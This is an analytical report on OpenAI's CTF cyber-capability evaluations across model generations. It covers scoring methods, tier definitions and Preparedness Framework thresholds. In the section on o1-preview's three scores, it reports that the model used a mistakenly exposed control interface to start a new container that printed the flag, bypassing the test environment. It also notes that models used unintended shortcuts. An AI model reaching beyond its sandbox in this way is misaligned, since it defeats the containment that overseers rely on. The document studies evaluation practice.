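# OpenAI's capture-the-flag scores by difficulty tier, from o1 to the GPT-5 models

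## Capture-the-flag challenges, the three tiers and OpenAI's risk levels

When OpenAI releases a major AI model, it publishes a system card describing how it tested the model for safety and what it concluded. From 2024, those tests included a set of hacking exercises known as capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges. OpenAI sorted the challenges into three tiers (high school, collegiate and professional) and reported what percentage of each tier the model solved. It considered these percentages when judging how much the model could help someone attack computer systems.

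Despite the tier names, the scores mostly can't be read as school marks, because of how OpenAI chose and sorted the challenges. Solving half of the collegiate tier, for example, does not generally mean that a model performs like a middling student.

### What a challenge looks like

Capture-the-flag (CTF) contests began in 1993 at DEF CON, a hacker convention, and grew into an important tool for security training, according to *NYU CTF Bench* (2024), a public collection of challenges for testing language models. The organisers build a small system with a deliberate flaw and hide a string of text, the flag, in it. A player who exploits the flaw can read the string and submits it as proof.

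In an invented example, an organiser sets up a website for a fictional bakery. A player orders a loaf and gets a receipt at a web address ending in 1042. The player changes the number to 1041 and sees a stranger's receipt, because the site doesn't check who is requesting it. The player then tries 1 and finds the baker's own test order, with the text "flag{rye_before_dawn}" in its notes field. The player submits that text to the contest and gets the points.

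In OpenAI's tests, the model acts as the player and types commands on a Linux machine with common hacking tools installed. Marking is easy because the model gets credit only if its string matches the flag. A match shows that the model obtained the flag, but not how it did so.

A CTF player also has advantages that a real intruder lacks. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), which covers a web-browsing research agent, points out that the player faces a single well-defined task, gets a hint on how to approach it, and knows that there is a vulnerability to find.

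For GPT-4o, the oldest model in this record, OpenAI drew its challenges from four categories. In the card for o1, its first full "reasoning" model (one that works through a long chain of thought before it answers), OpenAI (2024) listed five:

- **Web application exploitation ("web").** The flag sits on a virtual machine that runs vulnerable software. The solver has to attack that software over the network and get it to run code that fetches the flag. The bakery is a very mild relative of these.
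- **Reverse engineering ("rev").** The solver receives a program and has to work out how it functions in order to find the weakness that gives up the flag.
- **Binary and network exploitation ("pwn", gamers' slang for beating someone).** A program is running, and the solver looks for inputs that break it in a useful way.
- **Cryptography ("crypto").** The solver gets an encrypted flag, or faces a remote system that guards the flag with cryptography.
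- **Miscellaneous ("misc").** Everything else, from general puzzles to advanced security techniques. This is the category missing from the GPT-4o list.

In the o1, deep research and GPT-5 system cards, OpenAI discussed its results by difficulty tier, not by category, so readers can't tell from a higher score whether the model got better at cryptography or at attacking websites.

### Who decides the tier

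OpenAI said in the deep research card that its in-house cybersecurity expert manually judged whether each challenge requires high-school, collegiate or professional knowledge and skills. The label is therefore an estimate of the skill a solver needs. It may not match the contest the challenge came from, although the o1 card's phrase "high school, collegiate, and professional CTFs" could suggest that it does. OpenAI also did not report human scores alongside the models' scores, so "collegiate" does not mean that anyone tested college students on these challenges.

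Above the high-school tier, OpenAI added a written rule that it calls non-trivial exploitation. The solution must chain two or more exploitation steps, and copying textbook examples must not be enough to solve the challenge. The bakery challenge fails both requirements. The organiser could make it harder by hiding a password in the notes on order number 1, with every letter shifted three places along the alphabet. The player would then have to decode the password, log in as the baker and find the flag in the baker's account. This version chains several steps but still fails the second requirement, because every step appears in a beginner's course.

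The rule separates the high-school tier from the other two. Collegiate and professional challenges both have to meet it, so only the expert's judgement separates them. This matters a good deal because the record comes to depend mostly on the professional tier.

OpenAI's wording on the high-school tier shifted from card to card:

| Card | Where the non-trivial exploitation rule applied |
|---|---|
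| o1, December 2024 | Collegiate and professional. A footnote waived it for the high-school subset, which OpenAI did not use in risk evaluations |
| Deep research, February 2025 | All collegiate and professional challenges, and "most of the High School CTFs" |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | All collegiate and professional challenges, with no mention of high school |

Between o1 and deep research, OpenAI probably changed its description of the challenges rather than the challenges themselves. It reported updating fewer than 10% of them over time, to fix startup problems and other bugs, which is too few to turn a tier of simple exercises into a tier of mostly chained ones. The two descriptions are also compatible, because most challenges in a tier can satisfy a rule even if the tier is exempt from it. The sentence in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is harder to interpret, because OpenAI had switched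 to a harder set of challenges in July 2025 and the wording may describe different material. None of the three versions applies the rule to the whole high-school tier, so some of those challenges may be as simple as the bakery one.

Every challenge also needs a working environment, meaning that the vulnerable system starts up and can be attacked. The deep research card adds that each challenge must be public and come with at least a rough solution guide or script. A guide gives some assurance that the challenge can be solved. But other people may have posted the answer to a public challenge, which becomes important once a model can browse the web.

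### How many challenges there are

OpenAI tested GPT-4o on 172 challenges. The o1 card gives the number only as "over a hundred", and the deep research and GPT-5 cards are no more precise. None of these three cards includes a count for any tier.

This means readers can't tell from the published material whether a gap of five percentage points between two models represents one challenge or several. If the set had 120 challenges split evenly, each tier would have 40, and one extra solve would add 2.5 points. If the professional tier had only 20, one extra solve would add five points. Readers also can't combine the three tier scores into an overall score, because they don't know how much weight to give each tier.

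### Sorting by the clock instead

Some CTF benchmarks sort tasks by how long people take to solve them rather than by an expert's judgement. The best known is Cybench (Zhang et al., 2024), which uses tasks from past competitions and rates each one by the time that passed before the first human team solved it.

The fastest team's solve time measures difficulty in units, which a tier does not. Others can check a claim such as "The model solves most tasks that took the fastest team under an hour" against the competition's records, and it will mean the same thing in two years. But solve times depend on which teams entered and which task they opened first, and a task can take a long time because it is tedious. An expert can account for this when grading difficulty, and can also grade challenges that have no recorded times. However, outsiders can't check the expert's grading without the list of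 challenges, which OpenAI did not publish in these cards.

Princeton University's *Cybench* page describes 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions, chosen to span a wide range of difficulties. OpenAI's professional tier could easily be as broad. If it is, a model might quickly solve the easier half of the tier and then stall, and you couldn't predict that from the percentage alone. Solve times would have been more informative for tracking progress from model to model.

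### The first Preparedness Framework

The CTF scores stem from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published on 18 December 2023, which set out how the company would track catastrophic risks from its models and respond as those risks grew. The four risk categories were cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In each category, a model received one of four risk levels, from Low to Critical.

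The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), followed on 15 April 2025. It kept the High and Critical levels but reworded them, and it dropped the two lower levels. A few terms help in reading the thresholds. An exploit is a method or piece of code that turns a flaw into access. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. A hardened target is one that its owners have worked hard to protect.

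| Level | Cyber threshold, December 2023 | Cyber threshold, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Any help with cyberattacks matters only for non-programming work such as translation or data analysis, and the model cannot meaningfully carry out parts of an operation, such as turning a known exploit into an attack | Dropped |
| Medium | The model makes human operators more productive by a set factor (for example, more than 2x time saved) on key tasks such as developing a known exploit into an attack, moving through a network towards a goal, or staying undetected | Dropped |
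| High | With tools and no human intervening, the model finds high-value exploits against hardened targets and develops proofs of concept; or, given a detailed strategy, it carries out such operations end to end on its own | The model removes bottlenecks that now limit the scale of cyber operations, including by automating them end to end against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating both the discovery and the exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities |
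| Critical | With tools and no human intervening, the model finds and develops working zero-day exploits of every severity "across all software projects"; or, from a high-level goal alone, it devises and executes novel attack strategies end to end against hardened targets | The same two routes, except that the zero-days have to work in "many hardened real-world critical systems" |

The change to Critical made the level easier to reach, at least in principle, because testers could show that a model breaks "many" critical systems but could not show that it breaks all software. The threshold for High also seems somewhat lower, since "hardened" became "reasonably hardened", though the two versions differ enough in structure that a strict comparison is difficult.

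None of these definitions mentions CTF challenges, and CTF scores correspond to them only loosely. In the 2023 version, Medium was about people working faster with a model's help. In a mock scorecard in the same document, OpenAI sketched a CTF test that would have measured such help directly, by recording how much higher people scored in a hacking contest when they used ChatGPT. For the system cards, OpenAI instead tested the model working alone. Those results are surely evidence about how useful the model would be to a human attacker, but the evidence is indirect, and someone has to judge how much weight to give it.

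### Who turns a score into a rating

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body drawn from across the company, decides the risk level. According to the o1 card, the Preparedness team keeps "indicators" that link results on particular tests to possible risk levels. When a model reaches an indicator's threshold, or seems close to it, the group examines the data further before it settles on a level. A CTF score can therefore lead to a closer review, but it doesn't determine the risk level by itself.

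The 2025 version keeps the same logic but uses new terms. OpenAI distinguishes "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests used as proxies for the capability it worries about, from "deep dives", such as probing by human experts or outside assessors. A CTF set is a scalable evaluation. The Safety Advisory Group receives the results of these tests in a Capabilities Report and can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. The group then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects, and a board committee oversees the decision. Everyone involved in these decisions belongs to OpenAI, so the rating is the company's assessment of its own product, even where it has considered outside testers' findings.

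Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk was Medium or lower once safety measures were in place, and could continue developing it only if that risk was High or lower. Since April 2025, a model at High needs safeguards against severe harm before release, and a model at Critical needs them during development as well. OpenAI said it removed the Low and Medium levels because they had played no operational part in its preparedness work. A cyber rating after April 2025 therefore shows only whether a model has reached High or Critical, and two models below High can still differ widely in cyber capability.

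The April 2025 thresholds were still in force in late summer 2026. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI repeated the Critical threshold and said it could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, had reached it. Later in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it promised to revise the framework. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra was the first model it had rated Critical.

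### Pre-mitigation and post-mitigation models

Many of the earlier cards list the same model twice, as "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation". A mitigation is any measure that reduces risk, and the relevant one in these tables is safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The o1 card defines a pre-mitigation model as a research version that lacks the additional safety training and is never released in a product. The post-mitigation model has the safety training needed for launch. In the o1 card, "o1" on its own means the post-mitigation model.

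The distinction matters especially for hacking tests, because a model that has learned to decline requests for help with break-ins may also decline a CTF challenge, and an unattempted challenge counts as unsolved. A low post-mitigation score can therefore reflect refusals as well as lack of skill. The pre-mitigation score is usually the better guide to what the model can do. OpenAI asked for it in its 2023 framework for that reason, wanting to know the "worst known case", including versions fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse. The Safety Advisory Group gave the pre- and post-mitigation versions of o1 the same risk levels, to err on the side of caution.

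In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI committed to testing a version of the model that almost never refuses on these evaluations, even if that means building a separate variant. In the GPT-5 card, some of the biology tests include such a variant, called "helpful-only", but the discussion of CTF results uses the ordinary model names, gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini.

### The models in the record

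The dates are those of the system card or the release. "Codex" in a name marks a model that OpenAI tuned for programming.

- **August 2024:** GPT-4o, a general-purpose model without long chains of reasoning
- **September 2024:** o1-preview and o1-mini, early reasoning models
- **5 December 2024:** o1
- **January 2025:** o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model
- **25 February 2025:** deep research, which runs on an early version of o3
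- **February 2025:** GPT-4.5
- **April 2025:** o3 and o4-mini
- **July 2025:** ChatGPT agent
- **7 August 2025:** GPT-5, with gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini as its reasoning models
- **November 2025:** GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which the company held up as a sign of fast progress in OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*
- **December 2025:** GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex, the latter "very capable" in cybersecurity but still below High, in the judgement of OpenAI
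- **February 2026:** GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity
- **5 March 2026:** GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) the first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability
- **By August 2026:** GPT-5.6 Sol, also High
- **3 September 2026:** GPT-6 Astra, which the company released together with OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026)

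## What counts as a solve: twelve attempts at each challenge

A language model can respond differently each time it gets the same task, so it may find the flaw in a hacking challenge on one attempt and miss it on the next. OpenAI therefore ran every challenge several times, and its percentages depend on how many attempts it allowed and how it combined the results. For most models in this record, a score of 50% means roughly that the model solved half of the challenges at least once in twelve attempts, so it may have succeeded on fewer than half of its individual attempts.

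### A single attempt

A program called a harness connects the model to its Linux machine, which usually runs Kali, a version of Linux designed for security work. The harness runs each command the model writes and returns the output as text. Each exchange is one round of tool use. The model might scan the target for open services in the first round, read the code of a login page in the second, and run an attack script in the third. If the script crashes, the model can read the error message and try a corrected version. The attempt ends when the model submits a flag, gives up or runs out of rounds.

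Attempts can fail for reasons that have little to do with hacking knowledge. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), GPT-4o often began with a reasonable strategy and corrected mistakes in its code, but failed to switch strategies when the first one didn't work. It also printed files so large that they filled its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

OpenAI changed the allowance over time:

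| Card | Rounds of tool use per attempt | Attempts at each challenge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Up to 30 | 10 |
| o1-preview and o1-mini, September 2024 | Up to 60 | 12 |
| o3-mini, January 2025 | Up to 60 | 12 |
| Deep research, February 2025, to GPT-5, August 2025 | Not stated | 16 rollouts, for a pass@12 score |

GPT-4o therefore had a slightly harder test than the o1 models, even on identical challenges. The two extra attempts matter a little. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt, ten attempts give it a 40% chance of at least one solve, and twelve give it 46%. The extra rounds could matter more, because an attack that takes 40 rounds can't succeed under a limit of 30. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* attributes those later models' gains to better tool use and an ability to make use of long rollouts.

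### From attempts to a percentage

The simplest way to measure pass@12 is to run twelve attempts and check whether any succeeded, but then a single lucky run moves a challenge from 0% to 100%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) described a steadier method for programming problems, and it has become standard. For pass@12, the tester runs more than twelve attempts, then calculates how often a random selection of twelve would include a success.

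Suppose the model makes *n* attempts at a challenge and *c* of them succeed. Then:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* attempts out of *n*, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* attempts that all failed. The fraction is the chance of picking only failures, so one minus the fraction is the chance of picking at least one success. A tier's score is the average of that chance over its challenges.

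There are 1,820 ways to choose *k* = 12 of the 16 rollouts. If one rollout succeeded, 455 of those selections (a quarter) exclude it, so the challenge counts as 75% solved. If two succeeded, 91 selections exclude both, and if three succeeded, 13 exclude all three.

| Successful rollouts out of 16 | Credit under the standard formula | Credit if the tester may pick the best twelve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
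| 1 | 75% | 100% |
| 2 | 95% | 100% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 100% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 100% |
| 5 or more | 100% | 100% |

Chen and colleagues warn against estimating the chance of at least one success in twelve attempts by treating the observed success rate as the true one, because the result is too low on average. For one success in 16, this method gives 1 − (15/16)^12, or 54%.

The right-hand column is there because OpenAI's description of the scoring is ambiguous. OpenAI did not publish a formula with its descriptions of the CTF test. The deep research card states that OpenAI ran 16 rollouts and recorded pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts". If that means the best 12 of the 16, one success earns full credit and the score is equivalent to pass@16. It could also mean that OpenAI ran several sets of 16 under different settings and reported the highest-scoring set.

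The phrase stayed in the o3 and o4-mini card and in the web versions of two later ones, OpenAI's *chatgpt agent* and OpenAI's *gpt 5*. It is missing from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), where the company wrote only that it ran 16 rollouts and reported pass@12. The standard formula seems the most likely reading in all of these cards, since a tester who counted any success in 16 would presumably call the result pass@16.

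Counting the best twelve attempts instead of using the standard formula would raise a score modestly. In an invented tier of 40 challenges, six of which the model solved exactly once, it would add a quarter of a challenge for each of those six, or 3.75 percentage points in total. It would raise scores more for models that rely on one-off successes than for models that solve the same challenges repeatedly.

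### Many tries or one

Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt, and it can be far below pass@12. On the professional tier, deep research with browsing scored 29.6% on pass@1 and 70% on pass@12, with some help from solutions it found online.

If every professional challenge had given the model the same 29.6% chance, it would have failed all twelve attempts at a given challenge with probability 0.704^12, or about 1.5%. It would then have solved about 98.5% of the tier. It actually solved 70%, so its successes must have been concentrated on some of the challenges, while others stayed out of reach or nearly so. Here is how a few invented patterns compare:

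| Pattern across the tier | Pass@1 | Pass@12 |
|---|---|---|
| Every challenge has a 29.6% chance per attempt | 29.6% | 98.5% |
| 70% of challenges have a 42.3% chance, the rest none | 29.6% | 69.9% |
| 20% are certain, 56% have a 17.1% chance, the rest none | 29.6% | 70.1% |

The second and third patterns both fit the published figures. In one, the model is moderately reliable on most of the tier, while in the other it reliably solves a fifth of the challenges and is inconsistent on more than half. Per-challenge results would show which is closer to the truth.

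Pass@12 is the better measure for an attacker who can retry easily and can tell when an attempt has worked. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle, which already knows the tests, choose the best of *k* answers. An attacker can often do without an oracle, because an attempt either gets them into the target or doesn't. Ordinary programming has no equivalent check. For SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair real software, OpenAI uses pass@1 as its main measure, on the grounds that an engineer has to write the change without knowing the correct tests beforehand.

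Pass@1 is a better measure of reliability. An intruder on a live network may get only one try before someone notices. If a plan has five steps that must all work, and each succeeds 30% of the time with no retries, the plan succeeds about once in 400 attempts.

How far can retries go? Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an OpenAI paper on gpt-oss, estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to reach 75% on the professional tier. They fitted a curve of this form to its scores:

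pass@k = 100 · (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here *p* is the success rate of one attempt, and α reflects how similar the attempts are. With α = 1 the attempts are independent, and with α = 0.5, 144 attempts give the same chance of success as 12 independent ones. The paper calls the estimate naive, and it is optimistic because the curve always approaches 100%, even though there may be challenges the model will never solve. A curve for a whole tier can also flatten when the attempts are independent, because the model solves the easy challenges early and has only hard ones left.

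Wallace and colleagues think that hundreds of tries may be feasible for a well-resourced group working in private, such as one searching open-source code for vulnerabilities. They expect that many tries to deter someone who wants to avoid detection on a live system.

### How precise the scores are

In the o3-mini card, OpenAI (2025) calculates 95% confidence intervals for pass@1 with a method called the bootstrap. Say a model made 16 attempts at each challenge. For every challenge, the tester draws 16 results at random from those 16, putting each one back before the next draw, so some results can appear more than once and others not at all. This produces a slightly different score for the tier. The tester repeats the process thousands of times, and the confidence interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the scores.

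This captures only the luck in how the model's attempts turned out. OpenAI (2025) acknowledged in the GPT-4.5 card that the method can underestimate uncertainty when the dataset is very small or when a challenge's pass rate is near 0% or 100%.

The second problem is clearest when a model fails a challenge all 16 times. Every redraw then consists of 16 failures, so the bootstrap shows no uncertainty about that challenge. Yet a model with a 5% chance of solving it on each attempt would fail 16 times in a row 44% of the time, and would solve it within twelve attempts 46% of the time.

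The bootstrap treats the challenges as fixed, so its interval leaves out the uncertainty that comes from using a small set of them. If a model always solves 20 of a tier's 40 challenges and never solves the others, the interval has no width, which is correct for those 40 challenges. But as an estimate of how the model would do on professional-level challenges in general, 50% has a margin of about 15 points either way, because another 40 could well be easier or harder. The narrow interval is reasonable for comparing two models on the same challenges, but readers who want to know about professional-level hacking in general need the wider one.

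These intervals also describe pass@1, whereas the headline CTF scores are pass@12. Wallace and colleagues calculated intervals for pass@12 by redrawing attempts with replacement, and noted that the result can be skewed. One reason is that when only one of 16 attempts succeeded, drawing twelve with replacement misses it 46% of the time, compared with 25% under the standard formula. The redrawn scores therefore tend to be lower than the original score. Wallace and colleagues also labeled the intervals as 95%, although they used the 5th and 95th percentiles, which enclose 90% of the redrawn scores.

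One success can change a pass@12 score substantially. This happened in a related test, a cyber range, where the model has to carry out a whole attack on an emulated network. ChatGPT agent failed one scenario in all 16 trials at its release in July 2025. In August, OpenAI ran 30 trials and the model succeeded once, which raised its pass@12 on that scenario from 0% to 40% under the standard formula. The model need not have changed, because with a true success rate of 1 in 30, it would fail 16 trials in a row 58% of the time.

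### Scores as a lower bound

From the o3-mini card onwards, OpenAI cautioned that its CTF results "likely represent lower bounds on model capability", because better elicitation, for example through additional prompting, further training or longer rollouts, could raise them substantially. A solve shows that the model can complete a challenge, but a model that fails might still succeed with different tools, prompts or time limits.

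It is hard to know how much more the models could do, and the evidence is mixed. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, examined o1-preview on multi-step tasks before its release. According to OpenAI's system card for the model, METR got substantial gains from a small amount of work on the harness, the software around the model, and could not confidently set an upper limit on the model's abilities. Wallace and colleagues, however, trained gpt-oss on 264 CTF challenges and improved its professional score only slightly, within the margin of error. They also trained it on examples of successful runs and had it choose among several possible commands at each step, but neither addition gained more than four points. That suggests the original score was fairly close to what the model could do, though they acknowledge that their harness was simple and that more elaborate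 ones have helped in other studies.

OpenAI also adjusted the settings and tools by hand to improve the score of the pre-mitigation version of deep research without browsing, but did not do this for the other models. Part of that version's lead could therefore come from the extra effort.

The score is a lower bound only on skill at CTF challenges, which are tidier than real attacks, so it doesn't guarantee any minimum performance against a defended company network. It is also a lower bound only if the solves are genuine, because a model that copies a flag from a published solution gets a score above its real ability.

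The caveat is also in tension with how OpenAI uses the scores. To conclude that a model is below High, the company needs some confidence about the most the model can do, which a lower bound can't provide. Wallace and colleagues argue that poor performance is a strong sign that a model lacks skills it would need for autonomous attacks. That is plausible only if the testers tried hard to get the model to perform well.

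### What a recovered flag proves

A model can recover a flag without solving the challenge the organisers had in mind. In the harder version of the bakery challenge, the player is supposed to decode the baker's password and log in. But if the organiser carelessly left a backup of the customer database on the website, the player could download it and read the flag there without decoding anything, and the flag would still be valid.

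OpenAI wrote in a footnote that most of the solutions found by its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, were shortcuts the contest organisers had not foreseen. One challenge was meant to require an advanced form of Python reflection, in which a program inspects and manipulates its own parts while it runs, but a model solved it with a simple technique.

Shortcuts make the tier labels less reliable. If the expert judged a challenge by its intended solution, a model that solved a professional-level challenge with a shortcut may not have faced professional-level difficulty. Finding an easier way in that the designers missed is still a useful skill, because real attackers take the easiest route. The Python case is also some evidence against memorisation, because the public solution guides show only the advanced technique.

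OpenAI mentioned the shortcuts when explaining why both models scored higher on the professional tier than on the collegiate one, where they solved nothing. It gave two reasons: the professional tier was much larger, and its tasks were more diverse. Size alone doesn't raise the expected percentage, but it makes a score of exactly zero less likely. Diversity may have mattered more, since a wider mix of tasks probably includes more that have shortcuts.

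In one attempt, o1-preview got a flag through a fault in the test environment. A check that only compares strings would accept that flag, so someone has to read the record of the attempt to find out how the model got it.

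## Scores on the first challenge set, from GPT-4o to o4-mini

Between August 2024 and April 2025, OpenAI's best score on the professional tier rose from 1% to 59%. OpenAI kept mostly the same challenges, but it repaired some of them and changed how it ran the test, so the rise reflects both better models and a somewhat different test.

The table gives the scores without web browsing. Where OpenAI tested a model both before and after safety training, the table gives the score after training. "12 of 16" means OpenAI ran 16 rollouts and reported pass@12.

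| Model | Date | Attempts | High school | Collegiate | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 10 | 19% | 0% | 1% |
| o1-preview, near-final version | September 2024 | 12 | 26.7% | 0% | 2.5% |
| o1-preview, final version | September 2024 | 12 | 43% | 0% | 7.3% |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 12 | 28.7% | 0% | 3.9% |
| o1-preview, restated | December 2024 | 12 | 50% | 25% | 16% |
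| o1, near-final version | December 2024 | 12 | 46% | 13% | 13% |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 12 | 61% | 21% | 21% |
| Deep research | February 2025 | 12 of 16 | 82% | 55% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 12 of 16 | 53% | 16% | 2% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 12 of 16 | 80% | 55% | 41% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 12 of 16 | 89% | 68% | 59% |

Deep research scored higher when it could browse, largely because it found published solutions.

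### Three scores for o1-preview

In September 2024, OpenAI mainly tested a near-final version of o1-preview, which solved 26.7% of the high-school tier and 2.5% of the professional tier. OpenAI also reported that the final version solved 43% and 7.3%, about the same as the pre-mitigation model. The changes OpenAI made just before release thus raised the score on the high-school tier, the easiest, by about 16 points.

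Three months later, in the o1 card, OpenAI gave o1-preview 50%, 25% and 16%. It wrote that the results differed "slightly" from September's because of "updated evaluation methodology", but the collegiate score had risen from 0% to 25%, which is a large change. OpenAI didn't explain what it had updated. In both cards it described twelve attempts, up to 60 rounds of tool use and the same five categories of challenge, so the change must be in details that it left out.

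Repairs to broken challenges are one possible explanation. In September, OpenAI described a challenge whose container, the sealed-off environment that runs the vulnerable software, failed to start because of a bug in the test setup. The pre-mitigation version of o1-preview scanned the network for the container and found a control interface that the testers had exposed by mistake. It tried to fix the container, failed, and started a fresh copy with an instruction to print the flag. A model that missed this workaround would have failed the challenge every time, however good it was at hacking.

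OpenAI's repairs affected fewer than 10% of the challenges, but they could still have moved the collegiate score by 25 points because that tier was much smaller than the professional one. In an invented set of 120 challenges, for example, at most eleven could have been repaired. If five of those were in a collegiate tier of 20, and o1-preview could solve all five once they worked, its score would rise from 0% to 25%. This explanation is only a guess, since OpenAI didn't date the repairs, and a change to the prompts or the harness could have had the same effect.

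Someone who compares o1-preview's first score with o1's sees a healthy improvement on every tier. The next table splits that improvement into its parts, in percentage points, assuming that the December figures for o1-preview describe the final version:

| Source of the change | High school | Collegiate | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-final to final o1-preview, September test | +16.3 | 0 | +4.8 |
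| September test to December test, final o1-preview | +7 | +25 | +8.7 |
| o1-preview to o1, December test | −4 | −12 | −3 |
| Apparent improvement | +19.3 | +13 | +10.5 |

The change of test accounts for more than all of the improvement on the collegiate tier. When OpenAI tested o1-preview and o1 the same way, o1 scored lower on all three tiers.

### Why o1 scored below o1-preview

It is surprising that a model OpenAI presented as the successor to o1-preview scored lower on a hacking test. OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following, which is plausible because the model works by issuing commands in this test. If it writes a command in the wrong format, the harness may return an error or nothing useful, and the model can use up many of its 60 rounds on such mistakes before it gets to the security flaw.

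METR, an outside tester, had similar trouble with an earlier checkpoint of o1 (a version saved before training ended). Even after adapting its harness, METR judged that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly.

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes, two government bodies, also tested o1 before release. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the version they tested had problems with tool calls and output formatting, so they adjusted the prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors. With these changes, o1 solved 18 of 40 public cybersecurity challenges (45%) in the US tests. The comparison models included o1-preview, and the best of them solved 35%. o1 solved every challenge that any of them solved.

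In the British tests, however, o1 did worse than the best comparison model. On a separate set of 47 challenges, most of them private, it solved 36% of the tasks at "cybersecurity apprentice" level, against 46% for the other model. NIST cautions that smaller differences may fall within the margin of error. Formatting trouble probably explains much of o1's weak showing in OpenAI's test, but perhaps not all of it.

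In December 2024, the newsletter writer thezvi argued in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that OpenAI had largely tested an earlier and weaker version of o1 than the one it released. The main evidence was a set of public posts by Roon, an OpenAI employee, who wrote that the preparedness tests had used a checkpoint that "does not follow instructions as well", and that the released model was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way". According to thezvi, OpenAI did not respond substantively to a request for clarification over the following two days.

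Roon and OpenAI both blame instruction-following. However, thezvi disputed the value of the published scores, calling the cybersecurity results obsolete and uninformative about the released model.

OpenAI disclosed, in a single sentence of the card, that it had tested a "near-final" version of o1. It didn't explain how much that version differed from the released one. Such differences can matter a lot, since the final version of o1-preview had a professional score nearly three times that of its near-final version. OpenAI published both scores for o1-preview but only the near-final one for o1.

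The results are still somewhat informative. If the released o1 was better than the tested checkpoint, then 46%, 13% and 13% are a floor for its scores. But OpenAI and others later used these figures as though they were o1's actual level.

### Old scores beside new ones

In the o3-mini card, OpenAI compared the model with o1 and earlier models using scores copied from previous cards. It marked these scores "for reference only" because the older models had faced slightly older versions of the challenges. In the deep research card, OpenAI repeated the warning for o1 and GPT-4o and said their scores might be too low. The results for o3-mini and later models reflect OpenAI's updates.

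Repairs mostly favour the later model, because a challenge that doesn't start counts as a failure. They can occasionally lower its score, for instance if OpenAI closes an unintended route to the flag. o1's score is probably too low, both because it was tested before the repairs and because of the checkpoint used. o3-mini leads it by 15 points on the high-school tier and 8 on each of the two harder tiers. If OpenAI reran the released o1 on the repaired set, that lead could shrink considerably, and on the harder tiers it might disappear.

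This also affects OpenAI's claim in the deep research card that deep research, even without browsing, scored "nearly 3x higher than o1" on collegiate challenges. The published scores are 55% for deep research and 13% for o1, a ratio of 4.2. If "3x higher" means an increase of three times o1's score, the actual increase is 3.2 times, which is still more than three.

For deep research to have scored nearly three times as much as o1, o1 would need a score of about 19% or 20%, but OpenAI gave no such figure in the text of either card. OpenAI may have used the pre-mitigation version of o1 or an unpublished rerun, or it may have made a mistake. The published scores put deep research at about four times o1's score, though the o1 figure is probably too low.

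Ratios between low scores are sensitive to small changes. In a hypothetical collegiate tier of 20 challenges, one more solve would raise o1's score from 13% to 18%. Deep research's score would then be 3.1 times o1's instead of 4.2 times, while the gap would shrink only from 42 to 37 percentage points.

### When the professional tier looked easier

In 2024, models often scored no lower on the professional tier than on the collegiate tier, although one would expect scores to fall at each step from high school to collegiate to professional. GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1-mini each solved a small share of the professional tier and none of the collegiate tier in their original tests. o1 then scored 13% on both, and o3-mini scored 21% on both in January 2025.

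In September 2024, OpenAI attributed the reversal to the professional tier's greater size and variety. Size alone could matter, because a zero on a small tier is weak evidence that the tier is harder. For example, suppose o1-mini had a 3.9% chance of solving any given challenge in twelve attempts, which matches its professional score. In a hypothetical collegiate tier of 20 equally difficult challenges, it would have a 45% chance of solving none. With the final o1-preview's 7.3%, that chance would be 22%.

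The restated scores suggest another cause. On the December test, o1-preview solved 25% of the collegiate tier and 16% of the professional tier, which is the expected order. If the model was the final o1-preview, only the test had changed. Something in the September test apparently kept o1-preview from solving collegiate challenges that were within its ability, and it may have held back o1-mini too. OpenAI's explanation could still account for some of the original pattern, but part of that pattern went away when OpenAI updated the test.

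From deep research onwards, every model's scores fall in the expected order, although the two drops are very unequal:

| Model | Drop from high school to collegiate | Drop from collegiate to professional |
|---|---|---|
| Deep research | 27 points | 8 points |
| GPT-4.5 | 37 points | 14 points |
| o4-mini | 25 points | 14 points |
| o3 | 21 points | 9 points |

OpenAI's rule about non-trivial exploitation may explain this, because the larger drop comes where the rule starts to apply in full. The smaller drop suggests that OpenAI's expert did separate professional challenges from easier collegiate ones, but the two tiers are closer in difficulty than their names imply.

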